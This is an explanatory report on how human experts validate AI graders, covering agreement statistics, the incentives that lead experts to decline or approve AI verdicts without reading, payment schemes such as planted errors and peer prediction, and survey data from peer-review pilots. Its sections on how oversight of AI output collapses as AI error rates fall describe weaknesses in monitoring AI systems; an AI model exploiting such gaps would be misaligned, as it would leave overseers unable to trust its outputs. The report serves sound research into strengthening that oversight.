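# Human expert validation of AI-generated assessments: why experts decline, what payment changes, and how their checks calibrate AI graders

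## What experts are asked to check, and how agreement is measured

An AI grader is an AI system that scores, ranks or critiques work such as a student's exam answer, a research paper or another AI system's output. Researchers often call it an "LLM judge", after the large language models that do the grading. In expert validation, people qualified in the field judge whether the grader's assessments are right. Experts' time is scarce, so they usually see only a sample of the assessments.

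A chemistry department might use an AI grader to mark 1,000 exam answers as correct or wrong, then ask specialists to judge 100 of them picked at random. The department's findings will depend a good deal on what it shows the specialists.

The department can give specialists only the answers. The specialists mark them without seeing the AI grader's verdicts (blind grading), and the department then measures the AI grader against their marks, which serve as reference labels. The department can also give specialists what the AI grader wrote, such as its reasons for failing an answer, and ask whether those reasons are sound. Or it can show them each answer with the AI grader's mark and ask them to confirm or change the mark.

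Writing reference labels blind, without seeing the AI grader's marks, is the strongest test of a score. A specialist who has already seen a mark may drift towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Clicking "confirm" 100 times without reading also gives the AI grader a perfect record, whereas guessing at 100 blind labels lowers the agreement and gives the department a reason to investigate. If the department changes to a new AI grader, it can reuse the blind labels to test it on the same 100 answers without asking anybody again. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks independent reference labels as the strongest form of expert involvement.

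AI graders produce written criticism as well as scores, and there is a good case for having experts rate that criticism directly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, point out that two reviews of a paper can reach the same recommendation while finding entirely different faults, which a comparison of verdicts would count as success. They therefore had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least marginally significant, whether the evidence offered for it was sufficient. Rating each criticism lets experts catch a false one behind a sensible verdict. To catch faults that the AI grader failed to mention, someone also has to read the paper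 independently.

### From invitation to usable judgement

Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and a little over ten hours per scientist. At that pace, checking the chemistry department's 100 answers would take about 16 hours of specialist work, which the department has to get from people who have other jobs.

In a hypothetical example, a scheme invites 40 specialists, hoping that ten will check ten answers each. Sixteen accept, ten return a batch, and eight of those batches are usable. The acceptance rate is 40% (16 of 40). The completion rate, defined here as the share of invited specialists who deliver a usable judgement, is 20% (8 of 40). Dividing by the 16 who accepted would instead give 50%, so comparing schemes requires checking which denominator each one uses.

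People drop out at each step for different reasons. Some never read the invitation, or read it and see that the topic is outside their field. "Chemist" may be too broad a description if the answers concern one branch of spectroscopy. Kim and colleagues could only use papers for which they had a scientist from the matching subfield, which narrowed their choice. Among those who accept, some find that the work takes longer than they expected and put a deadline of their own first. A batch that does arrive can still be useless if the specialist left half the answers blank, misread the marking scheme, or failed a planted item. A planted item is an answer whose correct mark the department already knows, included to test whether the specialist is checking carefully.

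Fewer judgements make the result less precise, but often not by much. With agreement near 80%, a random sample of 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a random sample of 80 has about 9. Missing judgements can also bias the result if they differ from the rest. For example, if the department sorted the answers by topic, the two lost batches might hold the hardest topic. If the AI grader is right on 90% of the other 80 answers and on 50% of these 20, its accuracy over all 100 is 82%, but the department sees only the 80 and reports 90%. This is called nonresponse bias, and inviting more people does not remove it if the new people also avoid the hard topic.

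### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the AI grader and the expert give the same mark. Suppose all 100 judgements arrive and look like this:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader: correct | 75 | 10 |
| AI grader: wrong | 10 | 5 |

The two agree on 75 + 5 = 80 of the 100 answers, so percentage agreement is 80%. The expert marked 85 of the answers correct, so a program that marked every answer correct without reading any of them would reach higher agreement, 85%.

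Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the agreement goes beyond what two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall pass rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both graders pass 85% of answers. By chance they would both mark 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of answers correct and 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% wrong, for a total of 74.5%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; the program that passes everything gets 0. If the expert and the AI grader had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60, so a fairly good grader and a nearly useless one can have the same 80% agreement with an expert.

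Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That works when answers are marked correct or wrong, but not when they are marked on a scale, where giving a 1 instead of a 4 is a much more serious error than giving a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two marks, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two graders to the average squared gap expected by chance.

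An example with four essays shows how plain and weighted kappa differ. An expert marks the essays 1, 2, 3 and 4. AI grader A marks them 1, 2, 3 and 3, and AI grader B marks them 1, 2, 3 and 1. Each grader matches the expert on three of the four essays, so both have 75% agreement and a plain kappa of 0.67. Weighted kappa compares the average squared gap between the expert's and the grader's marks with the average expected by chance, which is calculated by pairing every expert mark with every AI mark. For grader A, these averages are 0.25 and 2, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875. For grader B, they are 2.25 and 2.5, so weighted kappa is 0.10.

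Spearman correlation compares the order in which two graders rank the items, regardless of the marks they give. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. When there are no ties, it is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If an expert ranks four papers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the AI grader ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, then S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Spearman correlation is well suited to picking the best ten applications from a pile, but it is a poor measure for pass marks because it doesn't detect consistent generosity. If the expert gives 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the AI grader gives 70, 80, 90 and 100, the correlation is 1 although the AI grader is 20 points too generous on each mark.

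### Why the yardstick is another expert

These figures mean little unless we know how well two experts would agree on the same items. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending roughly 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). If we assume for simplicity that each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the two would agree on 75% of all submissions, mostly because both reject the same weak papers, and kappa would be about 0.33. A kappa of 0.33 with one committee would therefore be a poor reason to fail an AI grader if a second committee does no better.

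Even a flawless AI grader would not agree with experts 100% of the time, because experts make mistakes, so 100% is the wrong target. If two experts each grade items as correct or wrong and are right 85% of the time, a flawless grader would agree with either expert on only 85% of items. If the experts' mistakes are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong, and so agree with each other, on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. An AI grader as accurate as the experts, with mistakes independent of theirs, would also agree with each of them 74.5% of the time.

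AI reviewers and graders can agree with human experts about as much as the experts agree with each other. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, while another human reviewer raised 25.8% of them. On MedHELM, a medical benchmark, Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, with 1 as perfect agreement) of 0.47 between a panel of AI graders and clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

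An AI grader can match the level of agreement between human experts and still be unsound. If the experts hurried, they agree with one another less, so their level of agreement is easier for the grader to match. The grader may also have learnt the same mistaken rule of thumb that the experts use, in which case they will agree on wrong answers.

Averaging expert scores can also make an AI grader look better than it is. Researchers often collect several expert scores for each item and report how well the AI grader correlates with their mean. The mean is a better target than any single expert's score because individual errors partly cancel out, but this also makes it easier to correlate with. Suppose each expert's score is the item's true quality plus that expert's own random error, and that quality and error have equal variance. Two experts' scores then have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 (rank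 correlation behaves similarly). An AI grader with the same amount of random error as one expert also correlates at 0.50 with any single expert, but it correlates at 1 / √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.63, with the mean of four experts. Comparing that 0.63 with the experts' 0.50 makes the AI grader seem more accurate than the experts, although it is no better than any of them.

The human gets the same advantage if one expert is left out and both that expert and the AI grader are correlated with the mean of the other three. In this example both correlations are 0.61, so the AI grader's apparent lead disappears.

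### A rating that Claude models made of Claude's work

AI graders now matter a great deal outside classrooms and journals. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Its main finding was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

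According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model then assigned each an automation level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

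The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and the 26% figure depends on the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, defines "collaborates" as AI doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above and none was rated fully autonomous, so at least 64% was rated "collaborates". If the Claude rater had placed a tenth of that work one level too low, the true share for "leads" would be above 32%; errors in the other direction would lower the 26%. Quadratic weighted kappa gives little penalty for one-level errors, so a rater could score well on it and still get the 26% wrong.

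In a blind check, people who know the work would rate a random sample of the tasks before seeing Claude's levels. Each task would need at least two raters, because two engineers may well disagree about where close direction ends and supervision begins. Outsiders would struggle to do this because the records are confidential. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers the broader question of how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

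## The theory of incentives: why declining, or approving without checking, can be rational

Suppose the chemistry department asks a specialist to check ten exam answers. If she works at the pace of the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, this takes about 95 minutes. At $100 an hour, the value she puts on her time, the check costs her roughly $160.

She may also face a complaint if she vouches for the AI grader and it later fails a student unfairly. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dispute that costs her $50,000 adds $50 to her expected cost. If she is a scientist reading confidential, unpublished papers, she may have to promise to keep away from similar work of her own. She may also worry about the people whose work she judges. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004, a draft of their 2005 paper in *Management Science*) lists fear of retaliation, conflicts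 of interest and a wish to be nice among the reasons raters withhold bad reports.

In return she gets a fee, perhaps some credit, a chance to learn how the AI grader works, and the satisfaction of doing her duty. If time and legal risk cost her $210 and the department pays $100, the other benefits must be worth at least $110 to her for her to accept. Anonymity would protect her from the authors, but she would lose the public credit.

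### Leaving the work to others

A validated AI grader is close to a public good, because everyone can benefit from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. Suppose 40 specialists would use the grader, and each batch of ten checks makes it worth $20 more to each of them. A batch then produces $800 of value for $160 of work, or five times its cost. The specialist who does the work gets only $20 of that value, so without a fee she loses $140 by taking part. The other 39 face the same choice, and if all of them decide on this basis, nobody checks anything.

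Her own batch also makes little difference to the result, because losing ten judgements out of 100 barely widens the margin of error.

People sometimes contribute anyway. Miller and colleagues cite a large eBay sample in which users left feedback on more than half of transactions, even though the feedback only helped others. But rating a seller is much quicker than marking ten chemistry answers, so the eBay figure is a weak guide to what specialists will do.

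Some specialists may also feel that they are training their replacement. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model workers who can invest in training an AI "twin" that imitates how they work. The twin helps them produce better work but could eventually replace them. An examiner who is paid to mark has a similar reason to worry about a validated AI grader. Refusing on her own won't protect her income, though, if other specialists will validate the grader anyway. A refusal matters more in a subfield with only three qualified people, or when specialists refuse together.

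### Approving without reading

A specialist can also accept the invitation, confirm every mark without reading the answers, and collect the fee. A higher flat fee makes accepting more attractive but gives her no extra reason to read, because she is paid the same either way. Miller and colleagues mention that staff at the news site Slashdot noticed moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments.

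Take a harder task, such as checking an AI grader's score for a research paper. An expert who approves the score without reading the paper is in trouble only if the score was wrong, which has probability e, and the department audits that paper, which has probability a. If P is her loss when the department catches her and c is the cost of checking, then checking pays when

a × e × P ≥ c

Suppose checking takes an hour, so c is $100, and P is $1,000. If the AI grader is wrong 20% of the time, the department has to audit half the papers, since 0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $100. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time, even auditing every paper isn't enough, because the expected penalty for approving blindly is only $50, half the cost of checking.

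| AI grader's error rate | Audit rate needed when P = $1,000 | P needed when the department audits 20% of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $2,500 |
| 10% | 100% | $5,000 |
| 5% | impossible | $10,000 |
| 1% | impossible | $50,000 |

A loss of $1,000 is also hard to impose. The department can't fine a volunteer, and to withhold $1,000 from a paid expert, it first has to offer her that much for an hour's work. It can stop inviting an expert, but that penalizes her only if she wants future invitations.

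The inequality assumes that a careful expert finds every wrong score. If she finds only 80% of them, reading removes 80% of her risk, and the required audit rate in the 20% case rises from 50% to 62.5%. The inequality also assumes that the auditor is always right, but in practice the auditor is another expert, who may disagree with an honest check and penalise it. But it also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which may keep an expert reading even when she has no financial reason to.

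Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, a worker sees an AI's answer and chooses an effort level between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, her chance of catching an AI error equals her effort x, and the effort costs her x²/2. If she earns a reward R for each correct answer and the AI's error rate is e, her effort adds x × e × R to her expected reward, because it only helps when the AI is wrong. She therefore chooses x = e × R, so the reward needed for a given effort is x/e. An effort of 0.8 always costs her 0.32, but to get it the employer must offer a reward of 4 when the AI errs 20% of the time, 16 at 5% and 80 at 1%.

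Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule that is linear in the number of correct answers, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. This result covers random spot checks. It also covers questions with known answers if the AI gets those right as often as any others. More elaborate rules, such as a large prize for a perfect record, might require less pay. For workers who care only about average pay, the lower bound for these rules grows with log(1/e). When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 1/e grows twentyfold and log(1/e) grows about threefold. Under both bounds, the required pay rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

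Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, had earlier called this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, a firm facing this paradox may delay adopting better AI, let the AI run unchecked, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI whose weak spots people can predict. The audit inequality shows why predictability helps. Suppose the AI scores five of 100 papers wrongly, and all five are among the 20 with heavy statistics. The error rate for those 20 is 25%, so auditing 40% of them is enough to make checking worthwhile for experts, who can skip the other 80. But the department needs good evidence that the errors cluster there.

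An expert may also skip the check when she shares the department's interest in getting the right answer. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person gains from a correct decision, loses from a wrong one, and pays an effort cost for working out the answer herself. She follows the AI when

(her accuracy − the AI's accuracy) × (gain + loss) ≤ effort cost

If an expert gains $100 for a right answer, loses $100 for a wrong one, and her effort costs $20, she follows the AI unless she is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than it is. An expert who would be right 90% of the time therefore accepts the answer of an AI that is right 82% of the time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

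*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In this example, a $4 bonus would be just enough to change the choice, since the extra accuracy is already worth $16. But the department has to be able to tell an independent decision from a guess or a slightly changed copy of the AI's answer.

### Planted errors, second experts and rated checks

The most direct fix is to plant wrong scores. The department takes papers whose correct scores it knows, shows the expert a wrong AI score for each, and sees whether she corrects it. Planting correct AI scores doesn't help here, because an expert who approves everything would pass. If a share s of the papers carry planted errors, checking pays when s × P ≥ c, even without ordinary audits. With c at $100 and P at $1,000, planting errors in 10% of papers is enough, however accurate the AI grader becomes.

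Yin and colleagues used existing survey and protein data to test a payment scheme based on planted errors, which they call "sentinel tasks". They estimate that the scheme would cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. These savings depend on workers responding to pay exactly as the model assumes.

Planted errors fail if experts can recognise them. If the department plants absurd scores, such as 2 out of 10 for an excellent paper, an expert soon learns to look for those and approve the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, but a very accurate grader makes few of these. The department must also know the correct score before it can plant a wrong one. This is easy for a calculation in a chemistry exam but much harder for the originality of a paper, where the department may penalise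 an honest difference of opinion. The department also learns nothing new about the AI grader from the time an expert spends on a planted error.

When two experts grade blind, neither sees the AI's score, so neither can simply approve it. Using two experts doubles the cost, and the department still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Paying them for agreement can make careless grading more profitable than careful grading. When most exam answers are correct, an expert who passes every answer without reading it can agree with a careful colleague more often than another careful expert would.

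Paying for agreement also discourages experts from reporting what only they can see. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who labels a picture and recognises an Iberian lynx. If she expects the other labeller to write "lynx", she earns more by writing "lynx" too. A chemist who spots a subtle flaw has the same reason not to report it, even though the department asked her because she can spot such flaws.

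The department could instead have someone rate the quality of each check and pay accordingly. Slashdot did something like this when it asked users to rate the moderators' ratings. Miller and colleagues object that this only moves the problem up one level, because the people rating the checks also need a reason to work carefully. Those raters could also spend that time checking more papers.

Sometimes the truth comes out later, for example when another laboratory repeats an experiment. Lehmann points out that even a small chance of this can make honest reporting the best strategy if the payment rule rewards accurate beliefs. That works for an opinion the expert already holds, because reporting it truthfully takes no extra work. But she may not spend an hour forming one, since a small chance of a reward may be worth less to her than the hour.

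### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay experts when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Miller and colleagues score each expert on how well her report predicts another expert's report, not on whether the two match.

Their numerical example carries over easily to criticisms that an AI grader has written. Half of the criticisms are sound and half are unsound. An expert who reads a criticism judges it sound 85% of the time if it is sound and 45% of the time if it is not, so experts judge 65% of all criticisms sound. The department knows these figures and proceeds as follows:

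1. The first expert reads the criticism and reports "sound" or "unsound".
2. From her report, the department calculates how likely a second expert is to say "sound". The probability is 71% if she said "sound" and 54% if she said "unsound".
3. The second expert reports separately, without seeing the first report.
4. The department pays the first expert according to the logarithm of the probability that it had given to the second expert's actual report.

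Suppose the first expert thinks the criticism is unsound. There is still a 54% chance that the second expert will call it sound, so if the department paid for agreement she would say "sound". Under peer prediction, an honest report of "unsound" gives her an expected score of

0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69

If she says "sound", the department predicts "sound" with 71% probability, but the true chance is still 54%. Her expected score is then

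0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

An expert can therefore expect to earn more by answering honestly, even if she thinks she is in the minority. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. The scores are negative, but the department can add a fixed amount to every payment without changing the incentives.

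Getting the expert to read the criticism at all costs more. Miller and colleagues show that the department can always make reading worthwhile by multiplying the scores by a large enough number, but in this example that number is very large. An expert who says "sound" without reading has an expected score of −0.656, while one who reads and reports honestly averages −0.632. If reading costs $100, that gap of 0.024 has to be worth $100, so a full point has to be worth about $4,150. An expert who says "sound" would then earn about $3,700 more if the second expert agreed than if he did not. If no payment can fall below zero, the average payment is about $2,500 per criticism. Payments vary this much because honest experts agree only 62.5% of the time in the example, so one expert's report is weak evidence of whether another did the reading. The scheme would cost less with experts who agree more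 often.

Under peer prediction, experts can also earn more by approving every criticism without checking it than by reporting honestly. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by changing her report if the others are honest. Saying "sound" every time is also an equilibrium, and it gives each expert a score of ln(0.71) = −0.34, which is better than the honest average of −0.63. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this problem as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the organiser must know the starting probabilities, such as the share of criticisms that are sound.

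There are partial fixes. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to choose the scoring rule so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. Miller and colleagues suggest picking the second expert at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder. They also describe a version in which the experts' gains and losses add up to zero, so the experts can't all earn more by colluding, though colluding would still save them the reading.

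Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid better, and a control group on flat pay was more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured flat pay. The result is a good reason to distrust peer prediction among people who can learn from repeated rounds, but it is weaker evidence about experts who each judge a few difficult papers.

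### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, described in Prelec's (2004) *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, scores answers without requiring knowledge of the starting probabilities. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, illustrates the idea with a question that most Americans get wrong: is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? In his survey 67% said yes and 33% said no (the capital is Harrisburg). On average, people had predicted 77% yes and 23% no. The score has two parts:

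1. The information score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. For "no" it is ln(0.33/0.23) = 0.36, and for "yes" it is ln(0.67/0.77) = −0.14. (The method uses a geometric average of the predictions, which this calculation takes to be 77% and 23%.)
2. The prediction score rewards people for forecasting the split accurately. It is zero for a perfect forecast of 67% to 33% and negative for anything else. Someone who predicted an even split would get −0.06.

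The minority answer wins here because more people gave it than the group had predicted, since even its supporters expected to be outnumbered. Similarly, an expert who thinks an AI grader's criticism is unsound treats her own opinion as some evidence that others share it, so she expects "unsound" to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly is therefore her best strategy, provided that the others are honest too.

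The proof assumes a very large group of people who start with the same beliefs, whereas a department may have only three experts for a paper. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a three-person example in which an honest answer has an expected score of −0.45 and a lie about 0.30. With a very large group, the same honest answer scores 0.19 and the lie −0.24. The paper's repaired version works for three or more people, but only for questions with two possible answers. It takes a second person's prediction, shifts it up or down according to the first person's answer, and scores the result against a third person's answer. A department could use it for "sound or unsound", but not for marks out of ten.

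Most people will never work through these formulas, so researchers have often just told participants that truthful answers will earn them more. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". He finds that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably, though most of these studies can't show whether the scoring did anything beyond the announcement. One experiment left out the announcement and showed participants their scores after each question. They gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which Lehmann counts as weak evidence for the scoring itself. He also describes a real class in which students graded one another under a related method, and the data showed a small but significant improvement. After reviewing more than 25 such mechanisms, he does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

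Peer prediction and the truth serum are harder to use when experts are checking AI graders. Both methods rely on experts' reports being similar because the experts have examined the same work. If the experts can all see the AI grader's verdict, or paste the paper into the same chatbot, their reports may be similar because they have copied the same AI, even if they never talk to each other. Hiding the AI grader's verdict prevents only the first kind of copying, so the department also has to find out whether its experts are using AI to do the checking.

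## Surveys and response records: how many experts take part, and what reasons they give

Few studies count how many experts refuse to check an AI grader's assessments, or ask them why. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary peer review of journal and conference papers, or from surveys of what researchers think about AI. Peer review is a fair comparison in some ways, because it asks the same people for a similar kind of effort. But an expert's attitude to AI might make them more or less willing to check an AI grader than to review a paper.

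### How many people answer

One of the fullest records comes from a survey about a part of ordinary peer review: looking up a cited source to check whether it supports the author's claim. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) emailed authors from two 2026 conferences, CHI (on human-computer interaction) and AAAI (on artificial intelligence), and offered about $10 for answering 49 questions. Of the 3,010 CHI authors contacted, 128 (4.25%) finished the survey, as did 98 of the 3,445 AAAI authors (2.84%).

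Two of the 49 questions were planted as attention checks. Eight CHI respondents and 13 AAAI respondents failed them, and one more from each group had never reviewed a paper. Excluding these 23 people left 203 usable responses from 6,455 invitations, or 3.1%. At that rate, a chemistry department that invited 40 specialists would get about one usable response.

The true rate among experienced reviewers is probably a little higher, because some of the emailed authors had never reviewed anything. Fang and colleagues left out authors in China because their gift-card service could not pay the $10 there. The gap between CHI and AAAI is too large to be chance, but the study was human-computer interaction research, so CHI authors may have found it more interesting.

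IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, got similar response rates from much larger mailings. The survey for *State of peer review 2024*, which was mainly about ordinary peer review, went to 94,884 researchers, and 3,046 (3.2%) answered after two reminders and the offer of a prize draw. The survey for *AI and Peer Review 2025* went to 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or co-authored a paper for the publisher's journals, and 348 (1.1%) answered. The two surveys went to different groups, so the drop doesn't show that the subject of AI put people off.

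Answering a survey is also a different decision from agreeing to check an AI grader. A specialist might ignore a long questionnaire from strangers but agree to check ten exam answers in her own subfield for a department she knows.

### Ratings of the AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot and its survey. The AI reviews were labeled as AI-written, gave no score or recommendation, and were added to at least two human reviews. The survey is closer to expert validation than most because committee members judged AI reviews of papers they were handling.

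The organisers attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and invited authors and committee members to fill it in. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review, for example that it overemphasized minor issues, on a scale from −2 to 2. They sent in 5,834 responses:

| Role | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
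| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

One person could send in several responses, so the response counts give only an upper limit on how many people took part. The committee's 2,759 responses came from fewer than 10% of its more than 28,000 members. The authors' 575 responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of those reviews.

AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of the nine measures of quality. Their largest leads were for accurately identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

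Some of the difference may come from the mix of raters. Biswas and colleagues pooled all the responses to calculate the overall averages, but committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews and only 35% of those about human reviews. Suppose committee members rate both kinds of review 0.5 on average and authors rate both 0. The AI reviews would then average 0.36 and the human reviews 0.17, a lead of almost 0.2 points even though neither group prefers them. If authors were the more generous raters, pooling would hide part of a real lead. The study's separate comparisons of AI and human reviews among authors and among committee members are more reliable.

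The timing may also have raised the AI reviews' ratings. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the questionnaire along with the rejection. They had less reason to resent the AI review than the human reviews, because it had made no recommendation. Resentment can't fully explain the ratings, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

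All of these are opinions about the reviews, and respondents could credit an AI review with finding a technical error without showing that the error was real. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

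### Authors' ratings of Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reviews a paper before its authors submit it, and only they see the review. Google researchers tried it at two conferences, STOC (on theoretical computer science) and ICML (on machine learning), and then surveyed the authors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports 124 responses from STOC and 733 from ICML.

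PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers for the two conferences. The 857 survey responses cover about 18% of those papers, or fewer if co-authors answered separately. That response rate is higher than in the other surveys, but these authors had already shown some interest. STOC's announcement, *Experimental Program*, describes PAT as optional, and at most about a fifth of ICML's 24,371 submissions can have gone through it.

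More than 90% of respondents at each conference found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML found it mostly or entirely factual. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful without finding most of it factual. An author can discard nine bad comments and still benefit from the tenth, but an AI grader that marks exams can't be wrong that often. A high satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that its assessments are right.

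Authors' reports of what they did afterwards are stronger evidence. At STOC, 11.6% said that PAT had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and at ICML 35.4% did. Jayaram and colleagues describe the ICML figure as more than one in three respondents' papers, but NeurIPS (2026), in a blog post about its own use of PAT, gives it as a share of the respondents whose papers had theoretical results. If half of the 733 respondents had such results, about 18% of all respondents would have reported a significant gap. The same post says that another ICML figure, the 31% of authors who ran new experiments because of the feedback, is a share of those whose papers contained experiments.

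Someone who wrote a proof can often tell quickly whether a bug PAT reports is real. But she will struggle to identify errors PAT missed, because she missed them too. Such errors never show up in the survey, so authors' ratings are a much better measure of false alarms than of missed errors. An outside expert who has not spent months on the paper would have to look for the missed errors.

Authors also have a personal stake in the AI feedback they rate. PAT's feedback was private and came early enough to help, which gave them reason to like it. At AAAI, the committee could use the AI review when deciding on the paper, so authors had a motive to dispute its criticisms.

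### Why experts decline

In its 2024 survey, IOP Publishing asked researchers what makes them more likely to turn down an invitation to review a paper. Answering in their own words, they most often said they were too busy or the paper was outside their field. Other common answers were a badly written abstract, a poor opinion of the journal or publisher, and conflicts of interest. These are reasons for refusing ordinary peer review, but most could apply equally to checking an AI grader.

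Experts who say they are "too busy" may not be short of time overall. Only 16% of the same respondents said they received too many review requests, while 54% said they received the right number and 30% had time for more. An expert can have enough time over a year but get an invitation in the week before a deadline, or can find the work dull and say "too busy" to be polite.

Among associate professors and more senior researchers, 28% said they received too many requests, compared with 9% of postdoctoral researchers and 7% of PhD students. The share was 30% in high-income countries and 10% in low- and middle-income countries. A department that recruits well-known professors is therefore competing for the people most likely to have too many requests already. Postdoctoral researchers may be easier to recruit, and in a narrow subfield they may know the technical details just as well.

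Experts don't always decline work outside their field. Fang and colleagues asked their 203 respondents what made citations hard to check. Time was the most common obstacle (87.7%), followed by finding the exact passage in the source (63.1%), mental effort (47.3%) and an unfamiliar field (43.3%). In separate interviews with 12 reviewers, one said that someone who doesn't know the field well can't verify 90% of a paper's citations. Another avoided strong criticism in areas where they lacked confidence. If specialists treat an AI grader the same way, some may accept invitations outside their expertise and leave the grader's marks unchallenged.

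Some of these obstacles are within the organiser's control. The department can give the specialist the marking scheme and the relevant textbook page, and tell her exactly what to check. Of the 188 respondents who consulted reviewing guidelines, 50.5% said the guidelines did not explicitly mention checking citations, and only 7.5% had seen detailed instructions. Reviewers who knew their guidelines better also reported checking more citations, but this may be because conscientious people do both.

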